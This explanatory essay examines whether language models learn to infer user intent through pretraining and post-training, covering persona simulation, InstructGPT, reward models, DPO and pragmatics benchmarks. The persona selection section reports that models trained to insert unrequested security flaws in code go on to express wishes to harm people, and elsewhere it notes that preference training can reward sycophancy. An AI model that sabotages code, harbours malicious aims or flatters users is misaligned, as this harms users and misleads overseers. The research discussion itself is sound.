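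Andreas's evidence about desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Language models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with a standard prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts revealed answers to the test questions. Mentioning the professor makes a certain kind of writer more probable, as the heading does in the France example. But the experiment didn't examine the models' internals, so the models may have picked up on a sober style of writing that tends to go with accuracy, without representing a desire to tell the truth.

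The paper's opening examples also need caution. In one, a model predicts that a physicist named Pat will expect a bowling ball and a leaf to fall at the same rate in a vacuum, but that a Pat who has never seen the demonstration will expect the ball to land first. OpenAI had already trained that model to follow instructions, so the example does not show what next-token prediction achieves alone. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a similar example from the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too. The model continued that David faced a dilemma and gave Linda a lukewarm reference. This is only one example, but it involves a conflict between two people's goals, which is much richer than whether a review is positive.

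### Whether shallow cues would do

The formula above cannot show that a network reasons about writers. It follows from the laws of probability and holds for any way of dividing up the possible situations, including ways unrelated to anyone's aims. In the France example, a network could reach the same 0.85 by learning that answers tend to follow certain kinds of headings, without any internal state that represents "answer page".

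There is reason to expect a network to learn a shared internal state, not just a list of such links. Suppose that ten cues indicate an answer page, and that twenty features of the later text depend on whether it is one. Linking every cue to every feature takes 200 connections, while linking each cue and feature to a single shared state takes 30. The shared state also helps with new cases. If training connects an eleventh cue to it, all twenty predictions improve at once. This efficiency is useful because networks have to predict far more text than they can memorise.

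Even so, economy favours whatever summary predicts best, which need not match anything people would call an intention. The sentiment neuron might be a running tally of praise and complaints. Researchers showed that fixing the neuron's value influences the output, but a tally could do that as well. Andreas acknowledges that systems trained without labels to discover hidden structure, such as the grammar of a language, often settle on the wrong structure. A few dozen labelled examples can help a great deal, so Andreas suggests adding documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals to the training data.

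The argument also supports some senses of intent more than others. Inferring an intent lowers a network's loss only as far as the intent affects the text. The text that follows a request for a translation differs greatly from the text that follows a request for a summary, so telling the two requests apart lowers the loss substantially. A tenant's unspoken hope of renewing a lease might change a word or two in an email to the landlord, so a network that missed it would have almost the same loss. One would therefore expect pretraining to teach requested tasks best and unstated underlying goals worst.

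### How much a stated intent improves prediction

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, measured how much knowing what a user wants helps a model predict the user's messages. Most work on chat assistants is about predicting the assistant's replies instead. They had GPT-4o summarise the user's general aim in each conversation, for example to get recommendations of places to see in Algeria, and then compared predictions with and without this summary in the prompt.

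The measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 50 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions. WildChat and PRISM are collections of real conversations between people and chatbots. The Llama models are from Meta.

| Model | WildChat, no intent given | WildChat, intent given | PRISM, no intent given | PRISM, intent given |
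|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 37.68 | 29.09 | 84.00 | 53.54 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 98.29 | 48.13 | 89.98 | 40.86 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 26.08 | 16.08 | 35.02 | 20.80 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 26.19 | 21.40 | 40.25 | 36.29 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on users' messages | 5.60 | 4.33 | 14.92 | 7.42 |

The summary cut the larger base model's perplexity by more than half, lowering average loss by 0.71 on WildChat and 0.79 on PRISM. The model predicted much better with this statement of intent even though it had not been trained to follow one.

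The experiment goes from intent to words, whereas the prediction argument is about going from words to intent. The two are connected, because in any consistent set of probabilities

$$\frac{P(\text{message} \mid \text{intent})}{P(\text{message})} = \frac{P(\text{intent} \mid \text{message})}{P(\text{intent})}$$

If having a certain intent makes a user twice as likely to send a message, seeing that message doubles the probability that the user has that intent. The base model's probabilities therefore imply that users' messages are evidence of what they want. This does not mean the network can use that evidence to infer an unstated intent.

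The summaries are also a problem because GPT-4o wrote them after reading the messages that the models then had to predict. A summary that mentions Algeria makes the word "Algeria" easier to predict, whether or not the model treats the summary as a description of a goal. Direct copying can't explain much, since on PRISM the summaries and users' own messages overlapped by only 1.68% on average, excluding common words such as "the". But a summary about Algeria also makes related words such as "Sahara" and "Algiers" more likely. Comparing the summaries with plain lists of topics would help separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the goal.

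*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the base models predicted users better. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely generated messages resemble real ones as a group, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and their instruction-tuned versions scored substantially lower. The table should therefore not be taken as evidence that instruction-tuned models predict users better. The prompts may explain the disagreement. Kang and colleagues gave base models a plain transcript ending in "User:", which suits those models, while Naous and colleagues tried several prompts for the instruction-tuned models and kept the one that worked best. Comparisons within a row of the table are safer, because only the summary changes.

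Kang and colleagues describe base models using the formula above, where z stands for a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals, and credit Andreas for the idea. In one test, models played a traveller with a private list of wishes, including outdoor seating. When the travel planner began by asking how they were, a base model replied that it was doing great, much as the real person had, while an instruction-tuned model immediately asked for places with outdoor seating. Overall, base models expressed about one wish per message, as people did, while instruction-tuned models expressed between three and seven, partly because they copied the wording of the list. This shows that base models are good at sounding like users, but "I am doing great" is a normal reply to that greeting whatever the speaker wants. Kang and colleagues also note that base models can lose track of a person's intentions in long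 conversations.

### A writer's intent and a request to oneself

Predicting what a user will say next is different from doing what the user asks. A base model might represent that the writer of "Please write me a poem about cats" wants a poem and still continue with "It's for my daughter's birthday", since the same writer could say that next. For a poem to come next, the text has to switch to a second writer who understands the request and is willing to help. The prediction argument is a reason to expect a network to represent the first writer's wish, but not to expect it to treat that wish as an instruction.

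Marks and colleagues gave this sentence to Claude Opus 4.6 without the formatting that normally marks a chat message. The model closed the quotation marks and continued with the technical details of a notebook file, which stores code and text together. It had apparently treated the request as text saved in a file. The model was a fully trained assistant that could recognise a request for a poem and write one, so the failure had another cause.

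People often describe base models as simulators, a term from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) presents a version of this idea in which a chatbot built on a base model plays a character. The chatbot's prompt begins with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, and the model continues the script. If the user asks for the capital of France, the model best stays in character by answering "Paris". The user's request is thus addressed to the character, and the network predicts what that character would say.

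Shanahan and colleagues add that the model does not commit to a single character. They compare this to the game of 20 questions. A person who thinks of an object sticks to it, whereas a chatbot only keeps its answers consistent with its earlier ones, and may name a different object if the user regenerates the final answer. Similarly, several situations in the formula can keep some weight until the end, so a model may respond to an ambiguous request without ever having settled on one interpretation. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot can avoid this by first writing down its choice in hidden notes.

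The role-play account is compatible with Andreas's claims but doesn't add support for them. Shanahan and colleagues decline to say whether characters exist as explicit representations inside the network, because they are looking for a good way to talk about its behaviour. They also restrict the account to base models, and suspect that the distinction between a simulator and its characters may begin to break down after reinforcement learning.

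### Persona selection

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic extend the idea to post-trained models. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about this character. Training on a reply makes the network more likely to simulate the kind of character who would give that reply to that request.

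This explains some puzzling results. Models trained to slip security flaws into code without being asked can start to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. That makes sense if sabotaging code is evidence of a malicious character. The same code does not have this effect if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because a helpful person might also write it on request. The network therefore learns different things about the Assistant depending on what the user wanted.

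Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions in a network's activations that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining, and that researchers can still use them to steer the model after post-training. However, a model that can represent a character does not necessarily act like it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers included material about a desired character in the training text from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of that character's values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap between the two models appeared only after post-training.

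A strict version of the theory, in which a post-trained model still only predicts text, is probably wrong. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promised to flip a coin and give the model a harmless problem about dice if it landed heads, or ask it to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply if it landed tails. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the message with the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%, as a good predictor should. Post-training had apparently made the Assistant's preferences affect even what the model wrote as the user. The researchers are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory covers, and Anthropic's shorter summary, *persona selection model*, also questions whether the theory will hold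 as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

The theory links predicting text to serving users. Helpful people try to work out what others want from them, so a network can simulate such a person better if it infers the user's intent. But the network's abilities limit what the simulated character can do. Marks and colleagues give the example of assistants that miscount the letters in "strawberry", where the character may be trying to answer correctly but the network can't supply the answer. Similarly, a network may learn how helpful people talk more easily than it learns to work out what a user wants. Its Assistant will then sound eager to help while misunderstanding the request.

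## How preference training changes a model's responses

Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 answered the question on about half of its attempts, but it also produced four multiple-choice options without choosing one. Like the model in the quiz example, it gave substantial probability to both a reply and exam-style text. InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, though not entirely correctly.

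Supervised fine-tuning and preference training both contributed to this change. The mathematics of preference training specifies how much more probable a preferred response should become, but not what a network has to learn to raise that probability.

### The InstructGPT procedure

OpenAI and its 40 or so contractors used a different dataset for each of three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors also wrote most of these prompts, because people seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions.
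2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers. OpenAI trained a reward model on every pair in each ranking, which is six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.
3. The fine-tuned model responded to about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored the responses. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. This step used no new human judgements.

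The reward model was a language model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), modified to output a score instead of a token.

Even in the first step, imitating contractors more accurately did not always produce responses they preferred. The model predicted unseen demonstrations best after one pass through the data, but OpenAI trained it for 16 passes because raters preferred the responses of models trained for longer.

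### From comparisons to scores

Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, points out that people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. But reinforcement learning needs a score for each response. The usual way to get scores from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

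Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses, and r(x, y) is the reward, or score, of response y to prompt x. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂. The logistic function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns a difference in reward, d, into a probability.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?", and an answer has a reward of 2 while another quiz question has a reward of 0. Raters then prefer the answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. If the rewards were equal, they would choose each response half the time.

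The reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of responses, without target scores. For each pair, training lowers the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the rater preferred and y_l is the other one. The loss is about 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower.

This formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the result. A comparison therefore can't show whether either response was good enough. If two replies to the tenant both leave the insults in the email, the one with better punctuation may win, and the reward model learns nothing about tone from that pair.

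### Reward minus a penalty

A model that only maximised the reward model's score might drift towards unusual responses that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

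Here π is the model being trained, and π(y | x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The reference model is π_ref, and D is the collection of prompts. The first term is the average reward of π's responses. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those responses. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities, and grows as the probabilities differ more. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

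For any reward function, the following model achieves the maximum:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each response's old probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β). Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the quiz example, the model began with a probability of 0.42 for an answer and 0.58 for other text. To keep the arithmetic simple, let this base model be the reference and treat all the other text as one response with a reward of 0. With β = 1, the new probability of an answer is

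$$\frac{0.42 \times e^{2}}{0.42 \times e^{2} + 0.58} \approx 0.84$$

Halving β to 0.5 changes e² to e⁴ and raises the probability to about 0.98.

The penalty explains why the model doesn't always answer when β = 1. If it kept its old probabilities, its average reward would be 0.84, with no penalty. If it always answered, its average reward would be 2 and its penalty 0.87, leaving 1.13. The best balance has an average reward of 1.69 and a penalty of 0.38, leaving about 1.30.

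With β = 0.5, the model answers 98% of the time, even though raters would choose the other text in 12% of comparisons. If that 12% came from users who wanted more quiz questions, training would have almost eliminated the response they preferred.

InstructGPT's objective included one more term, which rewarded the model for continuing to predict pretraining text well. Without this term, preference training made the model worse at some standard tests, including French-to-English translation.

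### Direct preference optimization

DPO uses the same solution to avoid training a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for any two responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

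$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Preference training averages the loss over all the pairs of responses. It makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, and adjusts the model most for pairs it still ranks wrongly.

In the quiz example, the model's own probabilities can stand in for rewards. With β = 1, the log ratio of new to old probability is about 0.70 for the answer, whose probability rose from 0.42 to 0.84, and about −1.30 for the other text, whose probability fell from 0.58 to 0.16. The difference is 2, the reward advantage the example started with.

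Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO in experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and DPO is much simpler to run. The two methods have the same optimal solution in theory but can produce different models in practice. PPO has the model generate new responses throughout training, whereas DPO normally uses a fixed set of response pairs.

### What reweighting leaves open

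Because the solution only multiplies the model's earlier probabilities, one might conclude that preference training only selects among things the model could already do. Rafailov and colleagues describe the purpose of this training similarly when they write that a language model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a similar claim about post-training in general.

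The formula does not establish that claim, because it applies to whole responses. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so small changes compound. If training makes each token in a 100-token response 10% more probable, the whole response becomes about 13,800 times as probable. A response that the old model would have written once in a million attempts would then appear about once in 73. "Reweighting existing responses" can therefore make a model produce responses that it almost never gave before.

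The formula also assumes the reward is known for every prompt, but raters judge only a limited number of prompts. Suppose a teacher types, "Write three more quiz questions like this one: What is the capital of France?" Raters would prefer a list of questions to "Paris". A model that had only learned to favour answers would get this wrong. To assign the right probabilities to responses on new prompts, a network has to predict what raters would want, which often depends on what the user is asking for.

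The network might already have learned the distinction it needs in pretraining, or it might learn it from the comparisons. As with supervised fine-tuning, the final probabilities could be the same either way. Adding a heading to the prompt, without any training, raised the base model's probability of an answer from 0.42 to 0.85, almost exactly the change preference training produces here with β = 1.

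InstructGPT's training generalized to some unfamiliar prompts. More than 96% of its training data was in English, yet when Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote one in French. Given the same prompt, GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the point, and InstructGPT often answered in English when people wrote in other languages. Still, the example suggests that post-training changed how the model responds to requests in general, not only to those resembling its training examples. This may have been possible because the model had already learned a general notion of a request during pretraining.

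### How much each stage contributed

With both models at 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and in 71 ± 4% when GPT-3 had a helpful prefix. These results combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Even an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Raters compared the largest InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had only the fine-tuning, which isolates the effect of preference training. They preferred InstructGPT 73.4 ± 2% of the time, where 50% would mean that preference training had added nothing. The fine-tuned model did better than GPT-3 with the prefix, so both stages helped.

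The choice of demonstrations also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned two other copies of GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, which are collections of standard language tasks with instructions. Raters preferred the FLAN model's outputs to those of the model fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts in only 29.8% of comparisons, and the T0 model's in only 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the collections' many classification problems and factual questions, since most customers wanted open-ended writing or ideas.

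InstructGPT also received more training than the fine-tuned model, so its advantage might not come from the comparisons themselves. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that helps separate these explanations. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and intermediate models from every stage of training. The team took a fine-tuned model that averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks and trained it further on a strong model's responses. Training it to imitate these responses lowered its average to 64.5, but using DPO to train it to prefer them to a much weaker model's responses raised its average to 72.9. The contrast with worse responses therefore provided useful training information that the strong model's responses alone did not.

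The table gives scores for the released models from each training stage of Olmo 3 Instruct, in two sizes. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges responses to open-ended requests. IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows exact instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. MATH contains competition math problems. The last column gives scores after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

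| Test | Size | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| IFEval | 7B | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| IFEval | 32B | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | 7B | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| IFBench | 32B | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MATH | 7B | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| MATH | 32B | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |

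DPO raised AlpacaEval scores by more than 20 points but changed scores on IFEval, which tests compliance with explicit instructions, by between −0.4 and 6.6 points. The IFEval changes may have been small partly because the models already did well on that test. The AlpacaEval gain came mostly from something other than better compliance with explicit instructions. It could reflect a better grasp of what users meant, or clearer or more detailed writing, but the score does not distinguish between these.

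### Whose judgement stood in for the user's

Ouyang and colleagues say they trained for "the inferred user intention" for simplicity, and they measured success mainly by contractors' preferences. The customers who had sent the prompts did not rank the responses, and the contractors did not know how a customer planned to use a response. Contractors marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous.

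Contractors rank replies on overall quality, so even when they guess the user's intention correctly, that guess is only one influence on the ranking. For example, a contractor who understands the tenant's message correctly may still rank a fluent reply above a clumsy one that handles the tone better.

Pairs of contractors agreed about which response was better 72.6% of the time. The reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose judgements they had trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other contractors. So they predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would. These figures measure agreement with contractors, and nobody checked the contractors' judgements or the models' predictions against what the users had meant.

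The instructions given to raters also affected InstructGPT's responses. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there is no way to predict this accurately, though the user presumably wanted to hear that the pumpkin would be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged so much partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims.

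Lambert uses an example close to the France question. A rater compares the reply "Paris" with a longer one that adds how long it has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower, and picks the longer one. A tourist might also prefer the longer reply, but someone filling in a crossword would not. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score for a given prompt, so it can represent this disagreement only as a small difference in reward and can't show that two groups of users want different things. Lambert adds that preferences change over time and with how a comparison is framed, which a fixed score can't capture either. Preference training can also reward sycophancy if raters prefer responses that agree with them.

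### Why assistants become worse predictors

A model that matches the frequencies in its training text has the lowest possible loss on similar text, so reweighting its responses must raise that loss. In the quiz example, if 42% of documents continue with an answer, the base model's average loss is about 0.68. Preference training would raise the loss on the same documents to 1.14 with β = 1 and to 2.16 with β = 0.5.

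Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real models in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They compared RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their base models on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers and news. The RLHF models had higher perplexity on every collection, even those made up of conversations with assistants, which one might expect them to predict better.

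Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection, and the RLHF models still did worse. If post-training had only changed a simple internal setting from "web page" to "assistant", a little training should have changed it back. This result makes a purely superficial change less likely, though they caution that they showed only that the old ability is not trivial to recover.

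They also collected 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's responses to the same prompt. When the model explained the differences between Python and JavaScript, for example, nearly all its responses shared several long passages in the same order, with varied text in between. The base models' responses had no such shared passages, even after the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used similarly varied wording overall.

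Li and colleagues call these repeated passages anchor spans and suggest that they work like an outline. To write a long, coherent response, a model has to keep its own future text fairly predictable, while a good predictor of other people's text has to allow for everything they might write. Getting better at writing such responses would then make a model worse at predicting other people's text. In support of this idea, simple probes of a model's internal activations predicted the tokens it was about to write more accurately for an RLHF model than for a base model. But repetitive text is easier to predict, so this result doesn't show that the RLHF model plans ahead.

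These RLHF models had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the narrowing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the narrowing stage by stage in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They generated 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The Think model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in DPO, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning. The Instruct model lost 38%, 23% and 5% in the same three stages, respectively.

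The two models went through the same kinds of training on different data. Think's fine-tuning examples came from only two other models, which may explain why its responses narrowed so early. A third version, which had reinforcement learning but neither of the other stages, kept 93% of the base model's diversity. Preference training is therefore one cause of narrow responses, and its effect depends on the data and the earlier training. Some narrowing is useful because it removes wrong answers.

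Worse prediction is ambiguous evidence about whether a model can infer user intent. A model that always answers the France question will predict the text of quiz books badly, even if it still distinguishes quiz books internally from messages sent by curious users.

### Post-training in 2026

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers repeatedly update the preference data, reward models and safety policies of deployed systems, rather than running the three InstructGPT steps just once. Language models also now make many of the preference comparisons that people once made. This is much cheaper, but the trained model can pick up the judging model's biases.

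Some preference pairs are labelled without judging the individual responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the pairs that trained Olmo 3 Instruct. In 125,000 of them, the preferred response came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model's response would be better. A GPT model judged another 125,000. The InstructGPT contractors tried to work out what each user wanted. Nobody did this when choosing the preferred responses in the first group of Olmo pairs, although the larger model may have done so when writing them.

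Other developers have models apply written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes how Claude uses the document that Anthropic treats as the final authority on its character and behaviour to create training conversations and rank possible responses. When a model's own rankings improve its responses, any new information about what users want can come only from the principles. The model must already have been better at recognising a suitable response than at producing one. But since Claude had already been through some post-training, this does not show that it learned to recognise good responses in pretraining.

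Programs can check whether a response follows some kinds of instructions, just as they check answers in mathematics and coding. Lambert gives the example of a request to describe the ocean in all lowercase letters. Code can check that explicit requirement exactly, but the result gives the model no information about why the user wants lowercase letters or what kind of description would help.

For tasks that a program can't check, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good response. A language model decides whether a response meets each one. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines the reward as the share of criteria that the response meets:

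$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v(x,y,c_i)$$

Here m is the number of criteria, c_i is one of them, and v is 1 if the judging model marks that criterion as met and 0 otherwise. A rubric for the tenant's email might require correct grammar, a calmer tone, the original facts and no new promises. A response that met every criterion except the calmer tone would score 0.75.

This rubric makes the tenant's communicative intention explicit, whereas a ranking would mix it with everything else a rater liked. But whoever writes the rubric has to recognise that intention first. If the line about tone is missing, training doesn't reward the model for noticing that the tenant is worried about sounding angry. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards also depend heavily on the quality of the model that applies them.

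Preference training has become a minor part of how some recent models are trained. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. To make the largest, the team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist models, including one for following instructions and recognising when not to answer. The specialists worked with tools such as search engines, and sometimes with simulated users, while automatic verifiers scored the results. The team then merged the specialists into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before reinforcement learning. They used preference pairs only in a brief final stage for two of the smaller models, to stop them from repeating themselves in loops.

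GPT-3 learned what a request looks like mainly from ordinary web text, but many recent base models have also been trained on large numbers of requests paired with the kind of response an assistant should give. The *K2-Horizon* team included examples of instruction following in the pretraining data, and later added transcripts of assistants at work before post-training began. Ettinger and colleagues added instructions and worked reasoning to the last part of Olmo 3's base training. If such a model follows instructions before post-training, that is weaker evidence about what predicting ordinary human writing can teach.

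## Tests of implied meaning and ambiguous requests at each training stage

If Esther asks, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies, "I have to work," Esther will take that as a no, although Juan never said so. Understanding this implied meaning, or implicature, takes pragmatic competence, the ability to work out what a speaker means from words and context. Raters' preferences for InstructGPT reflected this ability along with accuracy, tone and many other qualities. Tests with a known intended meaning isolate this ability better, and several groups have given such tests to models from different stages of training.

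### Implicatures that mean yes or no

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, took 600 exchanges of this kind from a published collection. They wrote out each exchange with the right interpretation at the end (Juan responded "I have to work", which means no) and again with the wrong one (which means yes). A model passed if it gave the right version the higher probability:

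$$p(\text{exchange, which means no}) > p(\text{exchange, which means yes})$$

Random guessing would score 50%. The model doesn't have to write anything, so a base model can pass even if its own most likely continuation is neither "yes" nor "no". The researchers averaged results over six prompt wordings and repeated the test with solved examples before each question.

| Model | Training | No examples | Five examples |
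|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | Base | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere 52B | Base | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Cohere command 52B | Cohere 52B, fine-tuned with a new instruction for each example | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| Flan-T5 11B | Fine-tuned with one instruction per dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| text-davinci-001 | OpenAI instruction-following model | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI chat model | 81.8% | 82.0% |

People averaged 86.2% on the implicature test. Ruis and colleagues concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced pragmatic understanding, and that the important step was fine-tuning on examples that each have their own instruction. Flan-T5, whose developers wrote one instruction per dataset, did little better than the base models. This fits the InstructGPT team's finding that raters disliked the outputs of models fine-tuned on datasets with instructions written this way.

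OpenAI had not published how it trained its best models, so outsiders could not tell what effect instructions, demonstrations or preference judgements had. GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3 in far more than its post-training. Cohere's two models make a better comparison because one is a fine-tuned version of the other. Fine-tuning raised the score by about 10 points when the prompt included five examples. Without examples, the difference was less than 2 points, well within the variation between prompt wordings.

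The fine-tuned Cohere model's score rose from 60.2% to 72.8% with one solved example. Ruis and colleagues thought it unlikely that one example had taught the model what implicatures are, and reran the test with random answers attached to the examples. The scores of the Cohere model and text-davinci-001 did not fall. The examples had apparently helped by making clear that a "yes" or "no" should come next. Low scores without examples may therefore be partly due to the format. They ran this check only on fine-tuned models, but GPT-3's 11-point gain from five examples may have the same explanation.

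The 600 exchanges also differ in how much context they need. If someone asks, "You know all these people?" and hears "Some," the reply means "not all" in almost any setting. "I've gotta get up early" turns down a nightcap only because drinking late makes it hard to get up early. GPT-4 beat the fine-tuned Cohere model mostly on exchanges that need little context, and the two did about equally well on those that need more. When prompts included worked reasoning, GPT-4 reached 86.5%, the human average. In one exchange, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and hears, "You can't rely on it." GPT-4 interpreted this as "no" under all six prompt wordings without reasoning, but when it reasoned first, it interpreted the reply under five of them as meaning that there is an unreliable bus.

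### Requests that fit more than one task

An assistant can also misunderstand the requested task if the user has left part of it out. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) argue that real requests are usually like this, since people rarely word them as carefully as benchmark designers do. Their benchmark, AmbiBench, has six simple tasks in which a model labels sentences X or Y. If "The hawk is in the canyon" is X and "The director is in the museum" is Y, the user might be sorting animals from humans, or outdoor places from indoor ones. "The hiker is in the meadow" would be Y under the first rule and X under the second.

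In the first experiment, models and people received two such sentences and an instruction that either stated the rule or withheld it. Given the rule, people were nearly perfect and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close. The 175-billion-parameter base model davinci did poorly, as did smaller models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When the instruction withheld the rule, most scores fell to about 50% or below, as expected. But people got every answer right when the hidden rule was whether the sentence contained a negation such as "is not", probably because a "not" stands out to human readers. Models did not favor the feature that stands out to people, though a user might unknowingly rely on them to do so.

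In the second experiment, the rule stayed hidden but participants saw up to 20 sentences, each followed by its correct label. Every sentence after the first has a one in two chance of separating the two possible rules, so the probability that the intended rule is still open after n labelled sentences is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

After five sentences this is 1/16. An ideal learner would almost always know the rule by then, and every model fell well short of that. But text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the human participants, who performed about as well as curie, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters. OpenAI's instruction training improved results at davinci's size but worsened them at curie's. Tamkin and colleagues concluded that models need to be large and trained on what they call human feedback data to approach or exceed human accuracy on these tasks.

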